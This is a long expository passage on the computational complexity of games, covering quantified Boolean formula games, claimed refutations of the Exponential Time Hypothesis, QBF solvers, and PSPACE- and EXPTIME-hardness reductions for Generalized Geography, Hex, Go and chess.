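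Their proof shows what a free choice of move changes. The usual way to shorten a long clause is to link short ones with new variables. Take the formula

x₀ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃)

If the player who wants it true moves first, she sets x₀ true, and after any reply she can still set one of the other variables true. Splitting the long clause gives

x₀ ∧ (x₁ ∨ z₁) ∧ (¬z₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ z₂) ∧ (¬z₂ ∨ x₃)

In ordinary logic this formula is satisfiable with the same values of x₀ to x₃, but she now loses the game. After she sets x₀ true, her opponent sets x₁ false, and she must set z₁ true. He then sets x₂ false, which forces her to set z₂ true, and he wins by setting x₃ false.

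Rahman and Watson replace each linking variable with a pair of variables, which produces the five literals. If her opponent sets one variable of a pair early, she gives the other the opposite value, which makes both clauses that contain the pair true. If she sets one first, he gives the other the same value, so the pair behaves like a single variable under her control. Neither player gains by setting variables in the pairs while original variables remain unset.

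### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PSPACE-completeness separates polynomial time from everything slower. For finer estimates, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and several lower bounds for quantified formulas relied on it. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm decides k-SAT, for every fixed k, in a polynomial number of steps multiplied by

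2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The O hides a constant factor in the exponent. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both results have machine-checked proofs.

The exponent falls below n very slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, it would still be about 0.13n for a formula with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the better of its two algorithms tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, tuned Anthropic's method and compared it with the best older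 algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, it becomes faster at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2 to the power 8.6 billion. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer will ever be given a formula large enough for these algorithms to help. Majdoddin also proved that no method in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the best older algorithms on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

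The refutation, though, removes assumptions that some bounds for quantified formulas relied on. Grigorjew and Lampis proved that the double exponential in k is unavoidable if ETH holds, even with four literals per clause. Their reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a QBF with only about 6 log₂(n + m) existential variables. A much better algorithm for such QBFs would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, with an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. The October algorithms do not come close to this, since their exponent is almost n.

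This bound therefore follows with no loss from a weaker hypothesis than ETH, although Grigorjew and Lampis derive it from ETH alone. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the weaker one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They conjectured that no algorithm decides formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0. Brunner and colleagues show that this hypothesis is consistent with the new algorithms and can replace ETH in many proofs, with slightly smaller exponents.

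The link that Calabro and colleagues proved has been affected more. They showed that any algorithm that solves formulas with three literals per clause and a prefix of the form ∀…∀ ∃…∃ in 2^(cn) steps, with c below 1, would give algorithms of almost the same speed for k-SAT, for every k. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which no single c below 1 works for every k, then ruled such algorithms out.

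The reduction starts from a contradictory list of conditions that becomes consistent if any one is removed. It pairs each clause of the original formula F with one condition, which applies only if the clause is true. The Universal player sets the variables of F. If he satisfies every clause, all the conditions apply and the Existential player cannot meet them. If he leaves any clause false, its condition no longer applies and she can meet the rest. The QBF is therefore false exactly when F is satisfiable. For m clauses, the reduction adds only about 4√m new variables.

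The reduction is still correct, but k-SAT now has algorithms faster than 2^(cn) for every c above 0, so the inequality places no limit on the quantified problem. Santhanam and Williams point out in *Beating Exhaustive Search for Quantified Boolean Formulas and Connections to Circuit Complexity* that the same reduction applies to formulas with clauses of unlimited length. For these formulas, Brunner and colleagues note, the conjecture that no algorithm substantially beats 2ⁿ steps is still open. An algorithm that solved the quantified problem in 1.999ⁿ steps would therefore refute that conjecture about ordinary satisfiability.

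Santhanam and Williams also found an obstacle to faster algorithms that depends on neither hypothesis. Their algorithms for formulas with a few blocks of the same quantifier improve only modestly on 2ⁿ steps, taking about 2^(n − c√n) for some constant c when there are two blocks and three literals per clause. They prove that substantially better algorithms for formulas with several blocks would show that some problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, has no Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Such algorithms may still exist, but finding one would settle what was a major open problem when they wrote.

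None of this affects the PSPACE-completeness of TQBF, because the midpoint construction does not rely on any hypothesis. The October algorithms also do not decide TQBF any faster, because they find or count assignments and cannot account for an opponent's moves.

### How solvers learn from lost plays

People use QBF solvers to verify hardware and software, among other things. A common type, described by AIhub, plays through the game and records why plays were lost. If a player has lost in position P, and position Q leads to P by a forced move, that player has lost in Q too. The solver stores such conclusions as new clauses so it doesn't repeat the same mistake elsewhere in the game.

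The false formula from the previous section is small enough to follow by hand:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)]

The Existential player loses whenever x₂ is false, because the last two clauses then contradict each other. The solver records this as the clause x₂. But x₂ belongs to the Universal player, who will set it false if that wins the game, and the Existential player has no later move that could satisfy the clause. The solver can therefore delete x₂ from it, which leaves an empty clause and shows that the Existential player loses however she plays. The solver never has to try a value for x₁, while the recursive algorithm would try both.

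Solvers can also record positions that the Universal player has lost. In their AIhub article, Beyersdorff, Böhm and Peitl report that this can make the method exponentially faster even on false formulas, although that player wins those games. The benefit was less consistent in their experiments with the solver DepQBF, perhaps because the theory assumes that the solver always makes the most useful choices.

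Since 2017, versions of a different solver, CAQE, have won every competition for formulas in the standard form, with all quantifiers in front and a matrix in conjunctive normal form. CAQE works through one block of quantifiers at a time, using an ordinary SAT solver to pick out the moves worth testing and skipping those that cannot be better than ones it has tried. *Towards Understanding the Complexity of CAQE* (Böhm and Beyersdorff, 2026) gives an example in which the Existential player has four opening moves, but one of them satisfies only clauses that another also satisfies. If the better move loses, so does the worse one, and the solver tests only three moves.

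Böhm and Beyersdorff proved that the basic form of CAQE is weaker than clause learning on formulas with a bounded number of blocks, if the SAT solver's work isn't counted. They attribute CAQE's success in practice to its heavy use of SAT solvers and to optimisations that their model leaves out.

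## Turning the formula game into Geography

Finding the winner of the game on a QBF requires evaluating the matrix once the variables have values, whereas in the children's game of naming cities, a player with no move left loses. Thomas Schaefer proved in *On the complexity of some two-person perfect-information games* (1978) that deciding who can force a win in a generalized version of the city game is PSPACE-complete. The proof turns a formula into a map on which the player who would lose the formula game runs out of moves.

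### The rules, and a limit on the length of play

Generalized Geography is played on a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. Starting from a marked node, two players take turns moving a token along an edge to a node it has not visited, and whoever cannot move loses. In the children's game the nodes are cities, with an edge from Paris to Stockholm because Paris ends in the letter that Stockholm begins with. The general game allows any directed graph. Richard Karp suggested this abstraction, as Burke, Ferland and Teng recall in *Winning the War by (Strategically) Losing Battles*.

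Every move uses up a node, so a play on n nodes lasts at most n − 1 moves. The general game is therefore also in PSPACE, because the search that solves the city game works here too and remembers only the current line of play. Fox and Geissler (2021), in *On the Computational Complexities of Various Geography Variants*, store the whole position after each move of that line, which takes memory proportional to n³. The University of Toronto lecture slides *PSPACE-Completeness* (2020) reduce this to about n by storing only the path, since the graph never changes.

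### Building the graph

The other half of the proof translates a QBF into a graph. The true formula from before serves as the example:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)]

Each variable becomes a diamond of four nodes. The top has edges to a "true" side and a "false" side, and both sides lead to the bottom. The bottom of each diamond leads to the top of the next, and the bottom of the last leads to a node c. Node c has an edge to a node for each clause, and each clause node has an edge to a node for each of its literals. Each literal node has one outgoing edge, back to its variable's diamond, so the node for x₃ leads to the true side of x₃'s diamond and the node for ¬x₃ leads to the false side.

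| Part of the graph | Nodes | Edges leaving these nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Three diamonds | 12 | 15 |
| Node c | 1 | 3 |
| Clauses | 3 | 6 |
| Literals | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 22 | 30 |

A formula with n variables, m clauses and L literals in its matrix produces a graph with 4n + m + L + 1 nodes and 5n + m + 2L edges. With 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals each, the graph has 2,001 nodes and 3,300 edges. Because the graph's size grows linearly with the formula's, the translation takes polynomial time, as the reduction requires.

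### Who chooses, and who gets stuck

The token starts at the top of x₁'s diamond, and the Existential player moves first. Here is a play in which she follows her winning strategy of setting x₁ true and x₃ to the opposite of x₂:

| Move | Player | Token goes to | What the move does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existential | true side of x₁ | sets x₁ true |
| 2 | Universal | bottom of x₁ | forced |
| 3 | Existential | top of x₂ | forced |
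| 4 | Universal | false side of x₂ | sets x₂ false |
| 5 | Existential | bottom of x₂ | forced |
| 6 | Universal | top of x₃ | forced |
| 7 | Existential | true side of x₃ | sets x₃ true |
| 8 | Universal | bottom of x₃ | forced |
| 9 | Existential | c | forced |
| 10 | Universal | clause x₂ ∨ x₃ | picks a clause |
| 11 | Existential | literal x₃ | picks a literal |
| 12 | Universal | nowhere | the true side of x₃ is already visited |

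Getting from the top of one diamond to the top of the next takes three moves, one free and two forced. Because three is odd, the players take turns choosing, just as the quantifiers alternate. Node c lets the Universal player pick the clause. Without it, the Existential player would pick, since she is to move at the bottom of x₃'s diamond. Lichtenstein and Sipser's *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* has no such node because its formulas end in ∀, so the Universal player is already the one to move.

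The Existential player could have lost at move 11 by picking x₂ instead of x₃. The literal x₂ is false in this play, so the token has never been on the true side of x₂'s diamond, and the Universal player could have moved there. She would then have been stuck, because the only edge from that side leads to the bottom of the diamond, which the token passed at move 5. If she had set x₃ false at move 7, both literals in the clause would have been false and she would have lost whichever she picked.

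The same reasoning works for every formula. If the Existential player can win the formula game, she plays that strategy in the diamonds. Every clause her opponent can then pick contains a true literal, and when she picks that literal he has no move left. If the Universal player can win, he makes some clause false and picks it. Each of its literals leads to an unvisited side, so he can move there, which leaves her with no move.

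### What the graph does to the argument

The dispute ends on a single literal, as it does under Hintikka's rules. In Geography, though, no referee has to look up the literal's value, because the visited nodes already determine it.

Visited nodes stay visited, so neither player can undo an earlier choice. The path through the diamonds records these choices and determines who gets stuck at the end. She may even win because of a choice he made. If he sets x₂ true and then picks the clause x₁ ∨ x₂, she can answer with x₂, and he is blocked by a node he moved to himself.

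All the difficulty comes from the six edges that run from literals back to diamonds. Without them the graph would have no cycles, so the rule against revisiting nodes would have no effect. One could then work backwards from the dead ends, labelling each node as won or lost. *On the shortest path game* (2015) credits Fraenkel and Simonson with polynomial-time algorithms for graphs without cycles, and Bodlaender with a linear-time algorithm for graphs of bounded treewidth (treewidth measures how closely a graph resembles a tree).

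Moving one of those six edges can change the winner. Redirecting an edge from the false side of x₂'s diamond to the true side gives the graph for the false formula, whose last clause is x₂ ∨ ¬x₃.

Counting wins tells us even less about the formula here than in the formula game. The graph allows 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 plays, and the Existential player wins exactly 24. She wins half the plays on the graph of any formula, true or false, because each literal is true in half the assignments. Two players who move at random will therefore each win half their games on average, whatever the formula.

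According to *On the shortest path game*, Schaefer's rule forbade using an edge twice but allowed players to revisit nodes. Lichtenstein and Sipser, who instead forbid revisiting nodes, still credit him with the theorem. The same graph works under both rules. Under the edge rule, the Universal player may return to a visited side, but the edge from there to the bottom is used up, so the Existential player is stuck. If the side is unvisited, the Existential player can go on to the bottom, and the Universal player is stuck. The Existential player therefore wins by pointing to a false literal. This is the game under the node rule with "true" and "false" exchanged for every variable, which doesn't change who can win.

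The reduction to Go requires a planar version of Geography, in which no edges cross, because a Go board is flat. The graph can be drawn so that the only crossings are between edges from literals back to diamonds, and a play uses at most one of these edges. Lichtenstein and Sipser replace each crossing with a small planar piece that leaves the winner unchanged. They then modify the graph so that each node has at most three edges.

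### Undirected graphs and matchings

The proof also needs the edges to be one-way. If the token may cross an edge in either direction but still may not revisit a node, the game becomes easy to solve. Fraenkel, Scheinerman and Ullman (1993) showed in *Undirected edge geography* that the player to move wins exactly when every maximum matching has an edge at the starting node. A matching is a set of edges no two of which share a node, and a maximum matching is one with as many edges as possible.

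To see why, suppose the starting node belongs to every maximum matching, and let M be one of them. The first player always moves along the edge of M that touches the token's node. This strategy can fail only if the opponent reaches a node that M misses. In that case, the path so far alternates between edges in M and edges outside it, starting with an edge in M and ending with one outside it. Replacing the path's M-edges in M with its other edges gives a matching of the same size that misses the starting node, which contradicts the assumption. So the first player always has a reply, and the opponent runs out of moves.

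If some maximum matching misses the starting node, the second player can follow that matching in the same way. If the first player ever reached a node outside it, the same exchange of edges would produce a larger matching, which is impossible.

Edmonds's 1965 method finds maximum matchings in polynomial time. One runs it on the graph with and without the starting node, and the player to move wins if removing that node makes the maximum matching smaller.

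The 22-node graph shows what happens to the reduction. With the directions erased, these eleven edges form a matching that covers every node:

- in x₁'s diamond, the top with the true side, and the false side with the bottom
- the top of x₂'s diamond with its false side, the bottom of x₂'s with the top of x₃'s, and the bottom of x₃'s with c
- the true side of x₂'s diamond with the x₂ of x₁ ∨ x₂, the true side of x₃'s with the x₃ of x₂ ∨ x₃, and the false side of x₃'s with the ¬x₃ of the last clause
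- each clause node with its one remaining literal

A maximum matching therefore covers every node, including the start, and the Existential player wins. But the graph of the false formula contains the same eleven edges, so she wins there too. She opens with the true side of x₁. If her opponent moves to the bottom, she goes back up to the false side, and he is stuck after three moves because both neighbours of that node are used. If he moves backwards along the edge to the literal x₁, the matching also provides a reply. On the directed graph, she couldn't go up from the bottom, and the matching strategy fails because the edge she needs may point the wrong way.

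Small changes to the undirected game make it hard again. Fraenkel and colleagues proved that if players use up edges instead of nodes, the problem is PSPACE-complete in general but polynomial on bipartite graphs, where the nodes fall into two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. If each player also has a separate token, the problem is PSPACE-complete on bipartite graphs too, according to *The Complexity of Undirected Partizan Edge Geography* (2026). *On the Complexity of the Misère Version of Three Games* (2014) proves that the version that uses up nodes is also PSPACE-complete under misère rules, where the player who cannot move wins.

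A single pass, available to whichever player uses it first, is also enough. Burke and colleagues replace each one-way edge with an undirected path of five moves that has dead ends attached. Normally a player wins by moving the token into a dead end, because the opponent is then stuck. While the pass is available, however, the opponent can use it, and the player who entered the dead end is stuck instead. That threat keeps both players on the path. Anyone who enters the path from the far end loses.

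### How such reductions go wrong

Most of the errors arise when replacing one part of a game with another. *The computational complexity of Undirected Vertex Geography with maximum height 3* (Tennenhouse and Yoshiwatari, 2026) lists the conditions that a replacement for a one-way edge must satisfy. The game, which Fox and Geissler derived from the board game Santorini, is played on undirected graphs whose nodes have heights. Leaving a node lowers it by one, a node at height zero disappears, and the token can't drop more than one level in a move. The game is easy with heights up to two. Fox and Geissler proved it PSPACE-complete with heights up to four, and Tennenhouse and Yoshiwatari proved the same for heights up to three.

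The proof requires that a player who enters a gadget from the correct end can get through it, that neither player can force a win inside it, and that a player who enters from the wrong end loses. The crossing must also take an odd number of turns, as a single edge does. The proof uses game trees because a written case analysis would have been hard to follow. The trees cover every choice one player could make but show only the best moves for the other.

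Leaving out node c shifts the turns by one, so the Existential player picks the clause and the Universal player picks the literal. The winning condition also reverses, so she wins if some clause has no true literal, that is, if the matrix is false. This mistake is easy to miss because both worked formulas still give the right winner. On the true one, she sets x₁ true and x₃ equal to x₂, which makes a clause false. On the false one, the Universal player sets x₂ true, which satisfies every clause. The error shows on a formula that no assignment makes false, such as ∃x (x ∨ ¬x). She should win, but he answers with whichever literal is true and she has no move.

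Parity errors can also come from how the game starts. In *4-uniform Maker-Breaker and Maker-Maker games are PSPACE-complete* (2025), which uses Geography to prove other games hard, Alice places the token on the starting node and Bob makes the first move along an edge. The problem is to decide whether Alice wins. Combining this version of the problem with a graph built for a first player who moves along an edge reverses every answer.

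If a prefix has two ∃ in a row and the diamonds are linked as usual, the Universal player sets the second variable. For example, ∃x ∃y (x ≠ y) is true, but the game on the graph corresponds to ∃x ∀y (x ≠ y), which is false. Adding a dummy variable between the two fixes this, as does adding a node on the link between the diamonds, so that crossing takes four moves instead of three. The error can be detected with two formulas that differ in one quantifier, only one of which is true, if the construction gives both the same winner.

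To make the graph bipartite, Lichtenstein and Sipser lengthen the diamonds of the existential variables so that each side has two nodes, one above the other. The edge from a literal must lead to the lower node. If it led to the upper node and the literal were false, the Universal player would move there, the Existential player would move down to the lower node, and the Universal player would have no move left. The Existential player would then win on the false formula ∃x (x ∧ ¬x).

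Changing the rules can also create an escape, even if the graph stays the same. Fox and Geissler study a version in which the player, after moving, may delete any node from which the token could have come, not necessarily the one it just left. Lichtenstein and Sipser's diamonds still work in this version with small changes, but their method of limiting the number of edges into a node does not.

Adding an edge from every node to a new dead end turns ordinary directed Geography into the misère game, where a player who cannot move wins. Moving to a dead end loses, because the opponent then cannot move, so a player goes there only when there is no other move. The same construction works on undirected graphs, but it doesn't show whether the misère game is hard there, because it starts from a game that can already be solved using matchings. For the undirected case, *On the Complexity of the Misère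 Version of Three Games* therefore starts from directed Geography and replaces each one-way edge with an undirected gadget.

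## Hex and Go as generalized board games

In Geography the token's position leaves each player only a few moves, whereas in Hex or Go a player can use almost any empty space on the board. This freedom doesn't make a game easy. *Quantified Boolean Formula Games and Their Complexities* (Burke, 2015) compares eight versions of the formula game, which differ in whether the players choose the variable, whether they choose its value, and whether they have opposite goals. The two versions with no choice of variable or value are easy because they allow only one sequence of moves, and the other six are PSPACE-complete.

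Players can move anywhere on the board, which complicates the hardness proofs because the players have to set the variables in the right order. The proofs for Hex and Go solve this with threats, so that a player who leaves the intended path soon loses.

### Hex and why someone always wins

A Hex board is a rhombus of n by n hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. The two players, Blue and Red, each own two opposite sides. They take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and the first to join their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. Stones never move or leave the board. The Danish poet and mathematician Piet Hein published the game in 1942, and John Nash reinvented it a few years later as a student at Princeton.

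Hex cannot end in a draw. Suppose stones fill the whole board, and consider all the red stones that connect to Red's top side. If they reach the bottom, Red has won. If they don't, the blue stones along the lower border of this red region form a chain from left to right, and Blue has won. The blue chain has no gaps because only three cells meet at any corner. On a chessboard four squares meet at a corner, so a diagonal pair of red squares and a diagonal pair of blue ones can block each other. The players can't both win, because their chains would have to cross. David Gale showed in 1979 that the absence of draws is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in topology.

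A game of Hex lasts at most n² moves, one for each cell. The search that solves Geography therefore works here too, and Hex is in PSPACE.

### Claiming edges and claiming nodes

One can draw a Hex board as a graph, with a node for each cell, an edge between neighbouring cells, and an extra node for each of Blue's two sides. Blue tries to claim nodes that connect the two extra nodes, and Red tries to stop Blue. In *A Combinatorial Problem Which Is Complete in Polynomial Space* (1976), Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan allowed any graph in place of the board and proved that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete.

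The problem becomes easy if the players claim edges instead of nodes. In this version, called the Shannon switching game, a Connector secures one edge per turn and tries to build a path between two marked nodes, s and t, while a Cutter deletes one unsecured edge per turn. Rahman and Watson (2020), in *6-Uniform Maker-Breaker Game Is PSPACE-Complete*, credit Alfred Lehman with working out in 1964 which player can win. If the Cutter moves first, the Connector wins exactly when the graph contains two trees that share no edges and cover the same set of nodes, including s and t. An algorithm can search for such trees in polynomial time.

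Take four nodes, s, t, a and b, with all six possible edges. One tree consists of s–a, a–b and b–t, and the other of s–b, s–t and a–t. Whenever the Cutter deletes an edge, one tree falls into two parts, and the Connector secures an edge of the other tree that joins them again:

| Turn | Cutter deletes | Connector secures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s–t | s–a |
| 2 | a–t | b–t |
| 3 | a–b or s–b | whichever of the two is left |

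The secured edges link s to t. The same method works on any graph with two such trees, because a secured edge can count as part of both. If the Connector moves first, one adds an imaginary edge between s and t and solves the game with the Cutter to move. The Cutter must delete that edge first, which leaves the original game with the Connector to move.

The method fails when the players claim nodes. Deleting a node removes all its edges, so a tree can split into many parts, and a single reply cannot rejoin them all.

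### Fitting the formula onto a Hex board

Even and Tarjan's proof that Hex is PSPACE-complete on general graphs allows a link between any two nodes. On a Hex board, each cell has at most six neighbours and no two links cross, so their proof did not settle whether the problem is as hard there. Reisch (1981), in *Hex ist PSPACE-vollständig*, proved that it is also PSPACE-complete on ordinary n by n boards.

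The construction relies on a pattern that Hex players call a bridge, in which two blue stones that don't touch share two empty neighbouring cells. If Red takes one of these cells, Blue can connect the stones by taking the other.

Kiefer (2003), in *Die Menge der Virtuellen Verbindungen im Spiel Hex ist PSPACE-vollständig*, goes through Reisch's gadgets one by one. Blue starts at one side and extends a single chain from gadget to gadget. Each gadget also has an exit to a wide route to Blue's other side. The route has three parallel lanes at every stage, so Red can't block it with one stone placed in advance. Blue threatens to enter the route at every step, so Red has to keep blocking.

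A gadget where Blue chooses has one exit on the left and one on the right. If Blue steps left, Blue threatens to take a cell with a bridge to the wide route, so Red must take that cell or one of the two cells in the bridge. Blue steps further left and is again one move from the route, so Red must fill the connecting cell as well. The chain then leaves by the left exit with Blue to move. In a gadget where Red chooses, Blue first steps into the middle, Red's reply blocks one side, and Blue leaves by the other.

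Another gadget rejoins the two sides of a variable, and another lets the chain cross a route to the far side. The last gadget tests a literal and has two entrances. While the players set the variables, the chain may pass through by one entrance, which forces Red to place a stone inside. When the players later test a clause, the chain arrives by the other entrance, and Blue plays a cell that would have a bridge to the wide route. If the chain has never been in this gadget, both cells of the bridge are empty and Blue wins. If it has, Red already holds one of them and takes the other to block the connection. The outcome depends on earlier visits, much as in Geography, but here Blue, the Existential player, wins by reaching a place the chain has not visited.

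The same method works for Maker-Breaker games, in which the players claim elements and Maker wins by claiming every element of at least one listed set. Hex is a game of this kind, where the sets are the possible chains. Schaefer proved in 1976 that such games are PSPACE-complete with sets of up to 11 elements. This limit stood for 44 years until Rahman and Watson lowered it to six. Their proof turns one choice by each player in the formula game into 16 moves, and a player who departs from the intended order either loses or gains nothing. *4-uniform Maker-Breaker and Maker-Maker games are PSPACE-complete* has since lowered the limit to four.

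Hex programs look for connections the opponent cannot stop and build large ones from small ones using two rules. One rule joins two connections that meet at a stone and share no empty cell. The other combines several ways to connect that each need one more move, if no empty cell belongs to all of them. A bridge is the simplest example of the second rule. Kiefer proved that deciding whether these two rules can join a player's sides is PSPACE-complete. Even a complete search with the rules would miss some won positions.

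### Who wins from the empty board

The first player can always win Hex from an empty n by n board. Hex is finite, has no draws, and both players see the whole board, so one of them must have a winning strategy. Nash's strategy-stealing argument shows that it cannot be the second player.

The argument depends on the fact that an extra stone of a player's own colour never hurts that player, and *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) explains why. If the player's strategy calls for the cell where the extra stone lies, the player already has that cell and can place a stone somewhere else. If the strategy never calls for that cell, the extra stone makes no difference.

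Suppose Red, who moves second, has a winning strategy. Blue can steal it by placing the first stone anywhere, ignoring it from then on, and treating Red's next move as the opening. Reflecting the board across a diagonal exchanges the two pairs of sides, so Red's strategy becomes one for Blue. Whenever the strategy calls for the cell with the ignored stone, Blue plays on any other empty cell and ignores that stone instead. If there is no other empty cell, the board is full and Blue already holds every cell the strategy requires. Both players would then have winning strategies, which is impossible. So Red has no winning strategy, and Blue must have one.

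The reflection requires a board with equal sides. On an n by n + 1 board, the player whose sides are closer together can win even when moving second, by pairing the cells and answering each move in the other cell of its pair.

The argument does not produce a strategy for Blue, because it derives Blue's moves from a winning strategy for Red, and no such strategy exists. It also does not identify a good first move, since it lets Blue place the first stone anywhere, and in actual play some openings lose. On a 2 by 2 board, a stone on the short diagonal touches one of Blue's sides and has two ways to reach the other, so it wins. A stone in a sharp corner can reach Blue's other side through only one cell. Red takes that cell, which touches one of Red's sides and has two ways to reach the other, so Red wins.

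Hex is usually played with a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's opening stone and so removes the advantage of moving first. The second player then has a winning strategy, which is to take the stone if the opening wins and leave it if the opening loses. Following this strategy requires knowing which openings win.

Knowing who wins thus gives little information about how to win, which can be difficult to work out even on small boards. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026) proved in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* that on a 5 by 5 board the first player can guarantee a winning chain of at most seven stones, but not of at most six. This settled a conjecture from 2004. On an infinitely long strip five cells wide, the first player can guarantee a winning chain of five stones. On an n by n board, the length of the shortest winning chain the first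 player can guarantee exceeds n by an amount that grows without limit as n increases.

### The boards solved so far

*New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports that nobody knows an explicit winning strategy for Hex that works on boards of every size, or even an opening move that always wins. The paper reports that all the winning openings are known on boards up to 9 by 9, and four are known on the 10 by 10 board. *Expected Work Search* (2024) also gives 10 by 10 as the largest board solved.

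Progress in solving Hex was slow. In 2002 Jing Yang, Simon Liao and Mirek Pawlak found a winning strategy for the 7 by 7 board by breaking it into local patterns. A computer search settled every opening on the 8 by 8 board in 2009. Jakub Pawlewicz and Ryan Hayward finished the 9 by 9 board in 2013, and the hardest opening took 111 days of computing. Their first winning opening on the 10 by 10 board took 63 days.

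Knowledge of Hex matters more in these searches than raw speed. The program in *Expected Work Search* examined over 93 million positions to solve the 6 by 6 board from the rules alone. With basic knowledge of Hex patterns, it needed 26 and solved the 8 by 8 board in under four minutes. But the gains from adding more patterns can be small. Fabiano and Hayward found more than 100 new patterns in which a program can fill in empty cells without changing who wins. Their preferred settings reduced the search by about 5% on three test openings and made almost no difference on a set of four. They expect larger gains on larger boards.

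On every Hex board that has been completely solved, which includes all sizes up to 9 by 9, any opening move on the short diagonal wins. Nobody has proved that this holds for larger boards.

### Go as a network of corridors

Go players place black and white stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players score mainly by enclosing territory.

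Lichtenstein and Sipser built a position in which the game depends on one huge white group. Black's stones surround it except for one gap. The group doesn't have two eyes, so White must lead it out through the gap and connect it to a safe white group. The gap opens into a network of narrow corridors that copies the graph from the planar version of Geography, with a corridor for each edge and a junction for each node where paths branch or merge. White acts as the Universal player and Black as the Existential player.

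At a junction where White chooses, White plays the first point on the left or the right. Black must reply at the matching point, or White will play there, capture three black stones and connect to a safe group. White then continues into the corridor and Black blocks again. After these four moves, Black's stones once more enclose the large group except at the end of the corridor, and it is White's turn. If White starts with any other move, Black can close the gap and win within two moves.

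The players test a literal at a junction that play can enter from the top or from the side. If play came through from the top when the players set the variable, it left a white stone and a black stone there. When play later arrives from the side, White has one forced move, and Black then shuts White's group in. If nobody has played there, White's move creates two ways out and Black can block only one. Black therefore wins by choosing a literal whose side of the diamond play has already visited, as the Existential player does in Geography.

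Go also avoids the parity errors that can spoil Geography reductions, because the shape of a junction determines which player chooses there, regardless of the length of the corridors.

Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that Go is PSPACE-hard, which means that every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. They could not show that Go is in PSPACE, so they did not call it PSPACE-complete. Captures free up points for new stones, so the number of points on the board does not limit the number of moves.

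### Ko and the length of play

The rules that Lichtenstein and Sipser used leave out ko. A ko is a place where Black can capture a single white stone and White can immediately capture the capturing stone, restoring the earlier position. Under the basic ko rule, White must move elsewhere before recapturing, and can then recapture on a later turn if Black hasn't closed the ko.

With several kos on the board, a player can satisfy the ko rule by moving in a different ko. Each ko has two states, depending on who captured last, so k kos have 2ᵏ combinations, and play can go through exponentially many positions. In 1983, J. M. Robson used kos as variables that the players can set and reset to prove that Go with the basic ko rule is EXPTIME-complete.

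Go under this rule is in EXPTIME because the rest of the game depends only on the board, whose turn it is, and which recapture the rule forbids. The method for chess, which lists all the positions and works backwards, therefore applies here too.

No polynomial-time algorithm can determine the winner from every Go position under the basic ko rule, because P is provably smaller than EXPTIME. Nobody has proved the same for Hex, because P might equal PSPACE.

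Some rule sets, including New Zealand's, forbid any move that repeats an earlier whole-board position. Under this "superko" rule, two identical boards can have different legal moves if the players reached them in different ways. An algorithm can no longer work backwards from a list of boards, and Robson's proof does not carry over. A game still ends, because there are finitely many positions, but it can last exponentially long. A search that remembers the current line of play then needs exponential memory, which puts the problem in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with that much memory. The established lower bound is only PSPACE-hardness. Robson showed in 1984 that banning repetition can make some EXPTIME-complete games EXPSPACE-complete.

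### Length as the dividing line

Any game that ends within polynomially many moves and whose positions can be written in polynomial space is in PSPACE, as Geography and Hex are. Without that limit on length, a game can be EXPTIME-complete, and a rule that depends on the whole history of play can make it harder still.

| Game on growing boards or graphs | Longest play | Difficulty of deciding the winner |
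|---|---|---|
| Shannon switching game on edges | one move per edge | polynomial time |
| Hex | n² moves | PSPACE-complete |
| Othello | fewer than n² moves, apart from passes | PSPACE-complete |
| Go with the basic ko rule | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go with no repeated positions | no polynomial limit | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |
| Chess without a move limit | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME-complete |
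| Checkers without a move limit | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME-complete |

The limit on length only bounds the difficulty from above. The edge game is as short as Hex, yet it is easy.

Chess and checkers, whose pieces can move back and forth, are EXPTIME-complete like Go. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess in 1981, and Robson proved it for checkers in 1984. Adding the fifty-move rule puts chess in PSPACE. The rule lets a player claim a draw after each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. On an n by n board there are fewer than n² captures, and pawns make fewer than n³ moves in total because they never go backwards. If someone always claims the draw, at most 100 moves pass between two such events, so a game ends after roughly 100 × (n³ + n²) moves, which is polynomial in n.

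Like Hex, a debate with a transcript short enough for a judge to read has a limited number of moves, which keeps it in PSPACE. That limit would be gone if the debaters could return to old points indefinitely, as players do in a ko fight.

### What the theorems leave open

The hardness proofs use artificial positions, with long corridors and huge groups that sensible players would not produce. So a fast algorithm that worked only on positions from ordinary games would not contradict the theorems.

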